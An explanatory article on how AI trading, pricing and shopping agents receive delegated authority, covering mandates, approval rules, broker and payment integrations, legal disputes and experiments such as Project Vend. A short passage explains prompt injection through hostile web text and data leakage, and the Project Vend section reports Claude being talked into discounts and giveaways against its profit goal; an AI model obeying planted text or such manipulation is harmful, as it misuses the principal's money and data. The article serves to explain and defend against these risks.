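# Delegated authority in AI trading and market agents: how software comes to set prices, allocate money and trade without case-by-case approval

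## What it means to hand a market decision to software

Delegated authority in markets means letting software set prices, allocate money or place trades instead of working out each case by hand. The *principal* is the person or firm the software acts for and whose money is at stake. The *agent* is the software. Many agents are narrow programs that follow fixed rules. An *AI agent* is a newer kind, built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots), that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a broker's order system.

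A principal may let software set a price, as when an online shop's software detects that a rival has cut a kettle to 28 dollars and matches the price. The software may also decide an allocation, which is a division of money or stock among uses. A savings app does this when it moves a customer's money out of shares and into bonds as she nears retirement. Or the software may carry out a transaction whose purpose somebody has already settled, as when a shopper tells an assistant program which train ticket she needs and the program picks the seller and pays.

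These decisions differ in how quickly mistakes appear and how easily they can be reversed. The shop can raise its price again within a minute, but anyone who has already bought the kettle keeps it. A poor allocation may take years to show. A completed trade is usually final, and the owner can only offset it with an opposite trade at the price then available. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, links the need for control to the fact that somebody can check a drafted memo before using it, whereas a submitted order has already changed the state of the world. Many systems also combine these kinds of decision. A trading agent may both allocate money and trade, by picking shares and then buying them, and its owner might reasonably trust it to place the orders but not to pick the shares.

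### The parts of a mandate

The *mandate* is all the authority that a principal grants to an agent. Suppose an investor puts 10,000 dollars into a brokerage account separate from the rest of her savings and connects an AI agent to it, as some consumer brokers now allow. She has to settle six things.

The objective defines success, which for her means growing the account over five years at roughly the risk of a fund that holds the whole American share market. The scope defines what the agent may do. It may trade shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) listed in the United States, in this one account. It may not borrow, trade options, bet on falling prices or transfer anything out. Since the agent can neither borrow nor reach her other accounts, she can lose at most 10,000 dollars.

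Limits apply within the scope. A *hard limit* blocks an action, and neither the agent nor its user can override it. For example, her broker rejects any purchase that would put more than 2,000 dollars into one company. A *soft limit* only triggers a warning or a request for confirmation. She gets a warning she can dismiss when an order would leave less than 500 dollars in cash.

The approval rule determines which actions wait for a person. The investor's *approval threshold* is 500 dollars. Larger orders wait for her approval, and the rest go straight to the market, which is called *auto-execution*. A threshold like this gives little protection by itself, because the agent could spend the whole account in twenty orders of 500 dollars without her approving any of them. The 2,000-dollar cap on each company prevents the agent from putting everything into one, but it could still spend the whole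 account across five.

Monitoring covers what she looks at and how often. She gets a message after every trade and reads the full log on Sundays. Withdrawal covers how the mandate ends. She has a *kill switch*, which cancels the agent's open orders and stops new ones, and she can also cut the agent's connection to the account. Neither step sells anything, so if the agent has bought 9,000 dollars of shares by the time she uses the switch, she still owns them and has to decide herself what to do with them.

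A retailer's mandate to pricing software has the same parts, with profit margin as the objective, a product list as the scope and a floor price as a hard limit.

### Formal and real authority

Delegating a decision raises what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates because doing the job herself would take too long or because the agent knows more, and for the same reasons she cannot easily tell whether the agent has done it well. If their interests differ, the result may suit the agent instead of her. For example, a human broker paid a commission on each trade has a reason to trade too often.

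Software has no career to advance, but it may still fail to serve the principal's interests. Its written objective may differ from the one she had in mind, and the company that supplies it has interests of its own. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an AI agent may also depend on a language model from one company, market data from another and a payment service from a third. The principal then has to check whether every financially important step stayed within her mandate, because her having authorised the agent at the top does not show that it did.

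A theory about human organisations is useful here. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she does better to accept his proposal, which gives him real authority while she keeps formal authority.

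In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their aims agree. A principal who has learned the payoffs picks her own favourite. One who has not accepts the agent's proposal, if he has one. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect

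*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term is the part of her payoff that comes from decisions over which the agent has real authority.

Suppose a manager at a retailer receives 400 proposed prices from a program each morning and can accept them all with one button. The program has good information on 90 percent of the products (*e* = 0.9), its proposals for those products capture 80 percent of the best attainable gain (*α* = 0.8), and that best gain is 100 dollars a product (*B* = 100). If she accepts every price unchecked, she can expect a gain of 72 dollars a product. Working out the right price herself raises the gain to 100 dollars, an average improvement of 28 dollars, or (1 − *αe*)*B*. If the time it takes her to work out a price is worth more than that, she is right to press the button. With a better program, say *α* and *e* both at 0.95, the improvement drops to 9.75 dollars, so even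 a diligent manager has less reason to check as the program improves.

Once she accepts everything on these terms, she keeps only formal authority. She could reject any of the 400 prices, but she has no basis for choosing which, so the program in effect sets every price that changes that day. Her acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because a manager who worked out all 400 prices herself and agreed with them would leave the same record while having real authority as well. The difference is whether she would have caught a bad proposal. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards while the formal rules stay the same, and market software tends to bring both.

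The theory's argument for giving up the right to overrule a subordinate looks much weaker for software than for people. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss can gain by giving up that right. A pricing program does not reduce its effort after an *override*, in which a person replaces the price, quantity or trade that the software proposed. Saving the principal's time is still a good reason to let software act alone.

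### From advice to discretion

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to AI agents. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) uses four steps for finance. A trading system can assist by retrieving market data, recommend trades, submit orders that a person has approved, or execute trades and adapt autonomously. Han argues that the underlying model may be identical at every step, but a firm needs more evidence to justify the outcome as the system's authority grows.

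Acting autonomously can mean anything from placing 500-dollar orders within tight limits to choosing a strategy freely, so it helps to split that category and to group assistance and recommendation together as advice.

| Step | The software | The person | In the 10,000-dollar account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gathers information and makes suggestions | Decides and acts | The agent suggests a fund and the investor buys it herself |
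| Approval of each action | Prepares an action and carries it out once approved | Accepts or rejects every action | The agent drafts each order and the investor confirms it |
| Action within limits | Acts alone inside set bounds | Watches and handles exceptions | Orders up to 500 dollars go through unattended |
| Broad discretion | Chooses the strategy as well as the trades | Reviews results and can shut the system off | The agent may change what it buys and how, at any size the account allows |

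Practitioners call the arrangement *human in the loop* when a person must approve each action before it takes effect, and *human on the loop* when actions proceed while a person watches and can intervene. Aghion and Tirole analysed something close to the on-the-loop arrangement under the name "contingent delegation". The subordinate goes ahead without asking, and the principal evaluates the project afterwards. Because stopping a project midway is costly, the principal stops it only when the loss from letting it continue would be larger. If reversing a trade costs an investor 15 dollars, it makes sense for her to reverse a purchase she expects to lose 200 dollars on, but to leave one she expects to lose only 5 dollars on.

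In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how far an agent operates without its user separately from how capable it is, so the steps don't measure how good the software is. A very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a crude one may run unattended on a small, well-defined job. They rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, so this role is a form of action within limits. They leave open how to keep approvers from approving without thought. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch, but no other means of control.

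A system can have different levels of autonomy for different actions, so its autonomy has to be assessed separately for each kind of action. The investor's agent can buy $300 of an index fund on its own but needs her approval to buy $1,200 of it, and it can explain options contracts to her but never trade them.

Sisodia proposes assigning the steps with a matrix that plots a decision's consequences and reversibility against the strength of independent checks on it. Software may execute within limits when the stakes are low, the action is easy to undo and the checks are strong. When the checks are equally strong but the stakes are high, software may prepare the action and a person signs off. When the stakes are high and the checks are weak, people keep the decision and use AI mainly for information. The small index-fund purchase easily qualifies for execution by software, since its price is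 public and the investor can resell within seconds on a normal day, but a plan to put most of a pension fund into one obscure company does not. Sisodia built the matrix from other people's findings and presents it as a framework, so it amounts to sensible advice. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) found that consumers mostly remain at the advice step.

### From order routing to AI agents

Early trading automation left almost all of the decision to people. The New York Stock Exchange's Designated Order Turnaround system routed small orders automatically, but a person still chose which share to trade, how many and when. The system went into operation in 1976, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

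By the 1980s computers were also triggering trades. In index arbitrage, a program compares the price of a stock-index future (a contract on the later value of a share index) with the prices of the shares themselves. When the two diverge, it sells the more expensive and buys the cheaper. The software determined when to trade by applying a rule that a person had written. Many experts said such program trading played a key role in the crash of October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Votes to Tighten Program Trading Rules* (1988). The New York Stock Exchange's board responded by barring members from using its high-speed SuperDot system for index arbitrage whenever the Dow Jones average moved more than 50 points in a day.

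An *execution algorithm* has a more limited task. It carries out a trade already decided on, choosing the timing, size and venue of each order. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, describes the versions used in the currency market. In its basic example, the program splits an order for 100 million dollars into 100 orders of one million and places them over time. The earliest programs followed a timetable fixed before the first small order went out, and other traders could spot the pattern. Later programs varied the size and timing at random. By the mid-2010s, programs were using statistical models to work out the timetable as they went along, in response to market movements.

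Even this narrow delegation shifts risk from the bank to the buyer. When a bank quotes a price for the full amount, the buyer knows the price at once and the bank bears the risk that the market then moves. With an execution algorithm, the buyer bears that risk until the last piece trades, and only then learns the average price. She also has to choose the provider, the type of algorithm and its settings, which takes some expertise. BIS found that some companies avoid execution algorithms for that reason.

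Developers had previously written trading rules by hand, but learning systems derived them from data. In the 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns used a year and a half of NASDAQ order data to train a program by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. People still set the task and the score, but the program derived from the data how to respond to each state of the market. Firms also used machine learning to forecast returns or volatility, and a person usually decided what to do with those forecasts.

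Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes this sequence as a move from automating rules to automating predictions and then workflows. An AI agent can choose which information to look up, how to interpret it, what trade to propose and which tool to use next. While an execution algorithm starts from an order, the agent in the 10,000-dollar account starts from a sentence about five years and market-like risk, and decides everything between that and the order. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes the same contrast, noting that such agents can devise new strategies as well as execute them. The older kinds of automation remain in use, and an AI agent's order may well pass to an execution algorithm on its way to the market.

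Gong also distinguishes what an agent proposes from what reaches the market, because approval rules, limits and supervision come between the two. Two firms could run the same model and receive the same proposal to sell at the same instant, but one might sell within a second while the other waits for a manager's approval.

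## How an agent gets access to an account and the power to spend

An AI agent usually works through its principal's account. It can trade or buy only if the company that holds the account lets it connect, or if it uses the same web pages as the principal. Several brokers built connections for agents in 2026, and the design of the connection determines much of the agent's mandate: what it can see, how much it can lose and whether anyone has to approve a trade first.

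### One order at Robinhood

Robinhood, an American broker that mainly serves individuals, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. Customers can connect an agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' software. The broker runs a server that lists the available tools and describes what each one does and the details it needs. The language model can use the account only by writing a request that names one of these tools. The program around the model sends the request to the broker and returns the answer to the model as text.

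The customer must first authorise the connection. *Live Trading with Robinhood*, FinAgent Orchestration's manual for its own trading software, describes the steps. The program sends the customer to Robinhood, where she signs in and approves the access. Robinhood then returns her to the program, which completes the link. This method, OAuth, gives the program a token that Robinhood can later cancel, and the program never learns her password. She also opens a separate agentic account and puts money into it.

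According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place trades only in that account, but it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including their numbers, balances and order history. The separate account therefore limits trading losses but does not protect privacy. If the investor with the 10,000-dollar account kept another 90,000 dollars in other Robinhood accounts, her agent could see those accounts too. Robinhood (2026) adds in its launch statement that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms.

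One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of ROAR, an example ticker, whenever its price falls 2 percent or more in a day. Suppose ROAR closed at $50 yesterday. The agent has to turn the instruction into a plan, which might run as follows using the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*.

| Tool call | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| get_equity_quotes | A current price of 48.90 dollars against a close of 50, a fall of 2.2 percent |
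| get_equity_tradability | ROAR is open for trading, including in fractions of a share |
| get_portfolio | The account has 6,000 dollars available |
| review_equity_order | A simulation of the purchase, with any warnings |
| place_equity_order | An order for 100 dollars' worth goes to Robinhood |
| get_equity_orders | The order has filled |

Simulating an order and placing it are separate calls, and a person can step in between them. At launch, though, Robinhood offered mandatory manual approval only for card purchases. For trades, it said agents would show customers a preview "when appropriate", and it warned that an agent told to act without asking could trade without confirmation. Approval of trades therefore depended largely on the customer's instructions to the agent, which are a weaker safeguard than a check by the broker because they work only if the agent obeys.

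When the order arrives, Robinhood checks that the account has enough money and that the order is within the broker's pre-trade limits. If the order passes, it goes to the market, where 100 dollars buys about 2.04 shares at 48.90 dollars each. Robinhood then sends a notification to the customer's phone and adds the trade to an activity feed. The first version of the service accepted only orders to buy shares or to sell shares already in the account.

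### Where each company puts the approval

Robinhood has since changed both who supplies the agent and how approval works. On 29 September 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app without connecting anything. They can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Manual approval of each trade is now on by default, and customers can turn it off at any time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a later product page, describes the same default and confirms that outside agents can still connect through MCP. Finder reported that agents could by then trade options and crypto, and that trade approvals were still rolling out.

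The company also plans Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. If a customer has left approvals on, a Loop that finds a trade overnight would presumably have to wait for the customer to approve it, so anyone who wants overnight trading has a reason to turn approvals off.

By late September, over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were calling Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or close to 200 times per account. A single order can take several calls (the ROAR order took six), and an agent that only watches prices makes calls all day without placing an order. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers appeared to use the accounts mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting agents against each other. The number of accounts therefore overstates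 how many people have handed over trading to an agent.

Public.com, another American broker, built its own agents and offered them first to selected members. It said at launch that they run entirely on its platform. A customer might type that any cash above 20,000 dollars should go into an index portfolio. The software responds with questions about timing, triggers and other conditions, according to eCommerceNews. AiNews reported that the software then turns the answers into a structured workflow, which the customer must approve before it starts. The customer approves each rule once, whereas a Robinhood customer with approvals turned on confirms every trade.

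Settling a rule's details in advance leaves the agent less to interpret but does not make the rule safe. Another of Public's examples buys same-day options if a large share fund falls more than 1 percent in the first half hour of trading. These options can expire worthless that afternoon, so an agent can follow the rule perfectly and still lose the whole stake. Under Public's terms, nobody can cancel or reverse a completed transaction, and customers are responsible for checking what their agents have done and pausing them if something is wrong. AiNews listed rebalancing and short selling among the features that Public planned to add.

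In February 2026 Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, introduced Agentic Wallets, which let software agents hold and spend digital dollars within caps on each payment and each session. Coinbase keeps the secret keys that authorise payments away from the language model. As with Robinhood's separate account, the principal can lose only what she puts in. However, there is usually no bank that could reverse a crypto payment.

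### Paying a shop

A trade happens mostly inside one broker's systems, so the broker can see the account, the order and the result. A purchase involves a shop, the shopper's bank and often a card network, none of which saw what the shopper asked her agent to do.

Alongside its trading accounts, Robinhood launched a virtual credit card for agents, with its own number and a spending limit that only the customer can change. By default, the agent cannot see the customer's main card number or other account information. The customer can require the agent to get her approval for every purchase, and she can delete the card at any time. The spending limit does not prevent the agent from buying the wrong item if the price is within the limit.

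Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is designed to record what the shopper wanted as well as what she paid. It relies on digital signatures, codes that show who approved a document and reveal any later change to it. AP2 calls each signed record a "mandate", a narrower use of the word because each record covers one shopping task rather than everything the agent may do. An intent mandate records what the user authorised. A cart mandate records what the merchant offered, with the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

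Suppose a shopper asks her agent to find a black desk lamp for no more than 60 dollars, and stays to finish the purchase. The agent finds one for 52 dollars plus 6 dollars for delivery. The shop signs a cart that lists the lamp and the total of 58 dollars, which commits it to that offer. Her phone shows her the cart, and she signs it too, for example by using her fingerprint to unlock a key on the phone. The agent then submits the payment with a record that she was present. If the shop later charges 68 dollars, she can use the signed cart to show that it agreed to 58 dollars.

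Now suppose the lamp is out of stock and she does not want to wait. She signs an intent mandate in advance that lets the agent buy the lamp in black for up to 60 dollars, including delivery, until midnight on Friday. On Thursday the shop restocks it at 55 dollars plus 4 for delivery. The total of 59 dollars meets her conditions, so the agent can complete the purchase without her, and the bank can see from the payment record that she was absent. If delivery had cost 6 dollars, the total of 61 would have exceeded her limit, and the agent should have stopped or asked her.

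Suppose a buyer signs an instruction to spend "no more than 60 dollars" on a lamp and doesn't mention delivery. A 55-dollar lamp that comes to 61 dollars with delivery meets the condition on one reading and breaks it on another. Her signature proves that she agreed to the words, but not what she meant by them. Someone also has to check the cart against the conditions before payment, because a signed record that is checked only after a complaint helps settle the dispute but does not prevent the purchase.

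The card networks start by identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, issues "agentic tokens", which are stand-in card numbers tied to a particular agent and to the cardholder's consent. Visa also offers stand-in numbers for agents, and in October 2025 it added the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an agent signs its messages to a shop's website so that the shop can tell the agent from a malicious bot. These credentials help a shop and a bank establish which agent is making the request and whose card it may use. They give less detail about what the shopper wanted, which AP2's records are designed to show. The approaches can work together, and Mastercard was among AP2's backers at launch.

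### Unclear instructions, old prices and hostile text

Robinhood warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or act on incomplete or outdated information. Either could easily happen in its own ROAR example, even though the instruction looks precise.

"In a day" could mean since yesterday's close or since the day's highest price. If ROAR closed at 50 dollars, rose to 51 and then slipped to 49.90, it has fallen 0.2 percent on the first reading and about 2.2 percent on the second. "Every time" is also ambiguous, and can affect spending more. Suppose the price drops below 49 dollars at the opening and stays there, and the agent checks it every five minutes. An agent that buys once a day spends 100 dollars, while one that buys at every check places 78 orders in a trading day of six and a half hours and spends 7,800 dollars, if the account holds that much. To the broker, each looks like an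 ordinary 100-dollar order. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported that Robinhood's support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. But that comparison comes after the purchases, and it settles little if the instructions support both readings. Public's questions before activation deal with the problem better, provided the software asks about the ambiguous wording.

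Information can also go out of date while the agent is working. If it checks ROAR's price at 48.90 dollars and then spends a minute reading news, the price may have recovered to 49.60 before the order goes in. The fall is now only 0.8 percent, but a market order would still buy, because it accepts the price available. The agent could instead place a limit order to buy at 49 dollars or less, which goes through only if the price still meets that condition when the order reaches the market.

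Hostile text is harder to deal with, because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the material it reads as text. A web page or post can contain a passage written to look like an instruction, and the model may follow it. Robinhood suggests having agents study news and social-media sentiment, so agents will read a lot of text by strangers, some of whom may own the shares they write about.

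The harm such a passage can do depends on the agent's tools. Robinhood's early list contained no tool for withdrawing money, so an agent that followed a planted instruction could make bad purchases but had no listed way to send the cash to a thief. The agent's ability to read every account is a bigger weakness, since an agent that also has a web browser or email could pass on what it has read. Keeping agents on one platform, as Public does, closes some of these routes. Outside text can still reach those agents, because Public's terms allow them to use news, articles and research from other companies.

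### When a platform refuses an agent its customer has authorised

All the products above rely on companies accepting agents as customers. Amazon has mostly refused them, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested whether an agent needs only the customer's permission to use the customer's account.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was concealing the assistant's activity and that undisclosed agents broke Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon sued in November, and on 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court found that the access probably broke anti-hacking law because Amazon had not authorised it, even if the account holders had. The order never took effect because the Ninth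 Circuit appeals court paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges held that the law applies to a person who enters a computer system, and that the user was the one who did so, using the assistant as a tool. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

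The ruling offers limited protection because the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, and left open claims for breach of contract. The judges added that a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, might lead to a different result. Many agents run on their maker's servers rather than the user's computer, so the court's reasoning could fail to cover them. On 10 September the full appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

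The court ruling did not oblige Amazon to let agents in. Later that month Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that passwords are kept in secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. The concern about passwords is reasonable, and a token like those Robinhood issues would address it, but Amazon also has commercial reasons for the block. It objects that agents bypass the personalised pages where it shows products to shoppers. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

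The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon accuses the company of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. A contract claim suits Amazon better because its customers have agreed to conditions that restrict agents, and a shopper can give an agent only the access she has herself.

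Banks can refuse agents on similar grounds. Their terms commonly forbid customers to share passwords, and their security systems screen for logins by strangers and by software. An agent that signs in with its principal's password breaks such terms, and the bank may mistake it for a thief. The agent can instead use a connection the bank has agreed to, but the bank can attach conditions. In September 2025 JPMorgan Chase and Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, announced a deal under which Plaid pays for access to customers' data, even though those customers have consented to share it.

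## What the agent is told to achieve

An agent's objective determines what it does with an account within its access and limits. Two programs may both have permission to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the afternoon. If one aims only for the lowest expected cost and the other also tries to avoid an unexpectedly high cost, they will sell at quite different speeds. An objective can be a formula with one best answer or a sentence like "run this shop at a profit". The broader the objective, the more the software has to decide for itself.

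### Selling shares at a chosen speed

An execution algorithm has a narrow objective, because somebody has already decided what to sell and how much. Selling quickly pushes the price down, since buyers will take a large quantity only at a discount. Selling slowly leaves the unsold shares exposed to movements in the market. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss gave the standard treatment of this trade-off in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000). Their program chooses the schedule that minimises

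*E* + *λV*.

*E* is the expected cost of the sale, measured against selling every share at the price when the order began. *V* is the variance of that cost, a measure of how far the actual cost may differ from the expected cost. *λ* is the risk-aversion weight, which the seller or her broker sets. It is the extra expected cost she will accept to remove one unit of variance.

In a simple version of the problem, selling *n* shares in an hour lowers the price she gets for them by *ηn* dollars a share, and the price recovers by the next hour. The price also moves at random, with a standard deviation of *σ* dollars over an hour. A seller who starts with *X* shares and has *T* hours should still hold

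*x*(*t*) = *X* sinh(*κ*(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(*κT*)

shares after *t* hours. Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh *z* = (*e*^*z* − *e*^−*z*)/2, and *κ* determines how much of the selling comes early. With one sale an hour, *κ* is the positive number that satisfies 2(cosh *κ* − 1) = *λσ*²/*η*, where cosh *z* = (*e*^*z* + *e*^−*z*)/2. With very frequent sales it is close to √(*λσ*²/*η*). A higher risk weight or a more volatile share therefore speeds up the selling, and a larger effect on the price slows it down. As *λ* falls to zero, the schedule approaches equal sales in every hour.

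Suppose she has 100,000 shares and four hours to sell them, *σ* is 0.40 dollars, and *η* is 0.000002, so selling 25,000 shares in an hour lowers their price by 5 cents.

| Risk weight *λ* | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | $5,000 | $37,400 |
| 0.000001 | 31,257 | 25,758 | 22,319 | 20,666 | $5,100 | $33,500 |
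| 0.00001 | 58,170 | 24,707 | 11,008 | 6,115 | $8,300 | $18,200 |

With the highest weight, she pays about 3,300 dollars more on average to halve the uncertainty. That could be worth the money for a firm that needs the cash tonight, but not for a pension fund with hundreds of other holdings. The program has no way to determine which kind of client it is trading for. If someone omits a zero and makes *λ* ten times too high, the program sells 58 percent of the shares in the first hour instead of 31 percent. Its log shows no fault because it did minimise the objective it was given. An agent told only to maximise its final balance effectively puts zero weight on uncertainty, which matters for the trading competitions between AI models discussed later.

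### Setting a price

A pricing program also has a formula to work with, but one part of it is much harder to measure. The program looks for the price *p* that maximises

(*p* − *c*) × *D*(*p*),

where *c* is the cost of one unit and *D*(*p*) is the number it expects to sell at that price. The shop knows what it paid for its stock. It sees demand only at prices it has actually charged.

Suppose a kettle costs the shop 20 dollars and sells 400 − 10*p* units a week at a price of *p* dollars. The most profitable price is 30 dollars, at which the shop sells 100 kettles and makes a profit of 1,000 dollars. But the software may underestimate how much price affects demand, perhaps because the shop usually raised its prices before Christmas, when people buy more anyway. If it estimates demand as 250 − 5*p*, which is correct at 30 dollars but too high at any higher price, it will charge 35 dollars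 and predict sales of 75 kettles and a profit of 1,125 dollars. The shop will actually sell 50 kettles and make 750 dollars.

Whether the program recovers depends on how it updates its estimates after the disappointing week. If it re-estimates the whole demand curve, the sales at 30 and 35 dollars are enough to find the true one. But it might keep its estimate of price sensitivity and lower only its estimate of how popular kettles are. It then cuts the price to 32.50, raises it to 33.75 after a better week, and eventually settles at about 33.33. At that price its weekly forecast of 67 sales is correct, but the shop makes 889 dollars a week when it could make 1,000. To discover the mistake, the program would have to try prices that look unprofitable, and an objective limited to this week's profit discourages that.

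The formula also leaves out anything that happens after the sale or elsewhere in the shop. A customer who feels overcharged for a kettle may buy her toaster from a rival. When rivals use similar software, setting each program to increase profit can lead to collusion, which a later section covers.

### Managing a bank's cash

Dividing money among uses is harder to reduce to a formula, because the principal may never have estimated the cost of each kind of mistake. Banks face this problem every day in the systems that settle large payments between them one at a time. A bank needs money at the central bank to send its payments. Setting aside too much is expensive, but payments are delayed if the bank sets aside too little.

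Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tested whether a general-purpose language model could make these decisions. They told OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training for the job, to pretend to be a bank's cash manager and asked what it would do in invented situations, with no real money involved.

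In the first situation, the bank had 10 dollars and two 1-dollar payments to make, and an urgent payment of 10 dollars might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers scaled the amounts up to billions. When they reduced the chance of the urgent payment to 0.5 percent, the model still held back both payments in every run, and at 0.1 percent it did so in seven of ten runs.

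Aldasoro and Desai regard this as a stable precautionary motive. It could equally show that the model judged the cost of delay poorly. With a 0.5 percent chance of the urgent payment, waiting is worthwhile only if delaying that payment would cost more than 200 times as much as delaying the two small ones. Some banks may face costs like that, but the prompt gave no costs, so the model had to assume them.

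The second situation added an expected receipt. The bank had 10 dollars, with payments of 1 and 2 dollars waiting. It had a 90 percent chance of receiving 2 dollars in the same period and a 50 percent chance of needing 10 dollars in the next. In nine of ten runs, the model sent the 1-dollar payment and held the 2-dollar payment, and in the other run it held both. The researchers rightly called the usual choice "not fully optimal". If the receipt arrives, the bank can send the 2-dollar payment and still have 10 dollars. If it does not, sending either payment leaves the bank with less than the 10 dollars it may need. Sending the 1-dollar payment therefore carried the same risk of a shortfall as sending the 2-dollar payment, but settled half as much.

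Only the third situation included costs. The model had to decide how much money to set aside at the start, which cost 1.5 percent. A payment of 5 dollars was due in the first period, and an urgent one of 10 dollars was 90 percent likely in the second. In each period the bank had a 99 percent chance of receiving 5 dollars. Late payments carried a charge, and the bank had to borrow at a higher rate to cover any final shortfall.

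The model set aside 5 dollars in eight runs and more in the other two. Five dollars is the right amount on these figures. Setting aside another 5 would cost a certain 7.5 cents to guard against a shortfall that has about a 1.8 percent chance of happening and would cost well under a dollar at any ordinary interest rate. However, in its reasoning the model put the chance of a shortfall at 0.045 percent, which is the chance that both receipts fail to arrive, even though one missing receipt is enough to leave the bank short. A supervisor who saw only the decision would have had no reason to suspect the error.

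The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode answer similar questions in an online form. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several transfers of $50 million from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to refer these cases to a person.

This evidence comes from one agent making hypothetical choices, in tests that left out the rules of real payment systems and the reactions of other banks. Aldasoro and Desai warn that such agents might do badly in a crisis unlike anything in their training data, and that many banks using similar systems could react in the same way. They recommend keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions. In the journal version, they ask the more modest question of whether models can "assist with" these tasks.

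### Running a shop

An instruction to run a business covers pricing, allocation and trading at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried this in 2025 with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent was instructed to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

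Claude chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without Claude's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful ones.

The shop lost money. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs 15 dollars online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for 3 dollars next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claude quoted prices without checking their cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large batch of cubes that Claude bought and then sold at a loss.

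Employees also talked Claude into handing out discount codes, reducing prices it had already quoted and giving some items away. One employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) shows that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claude then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

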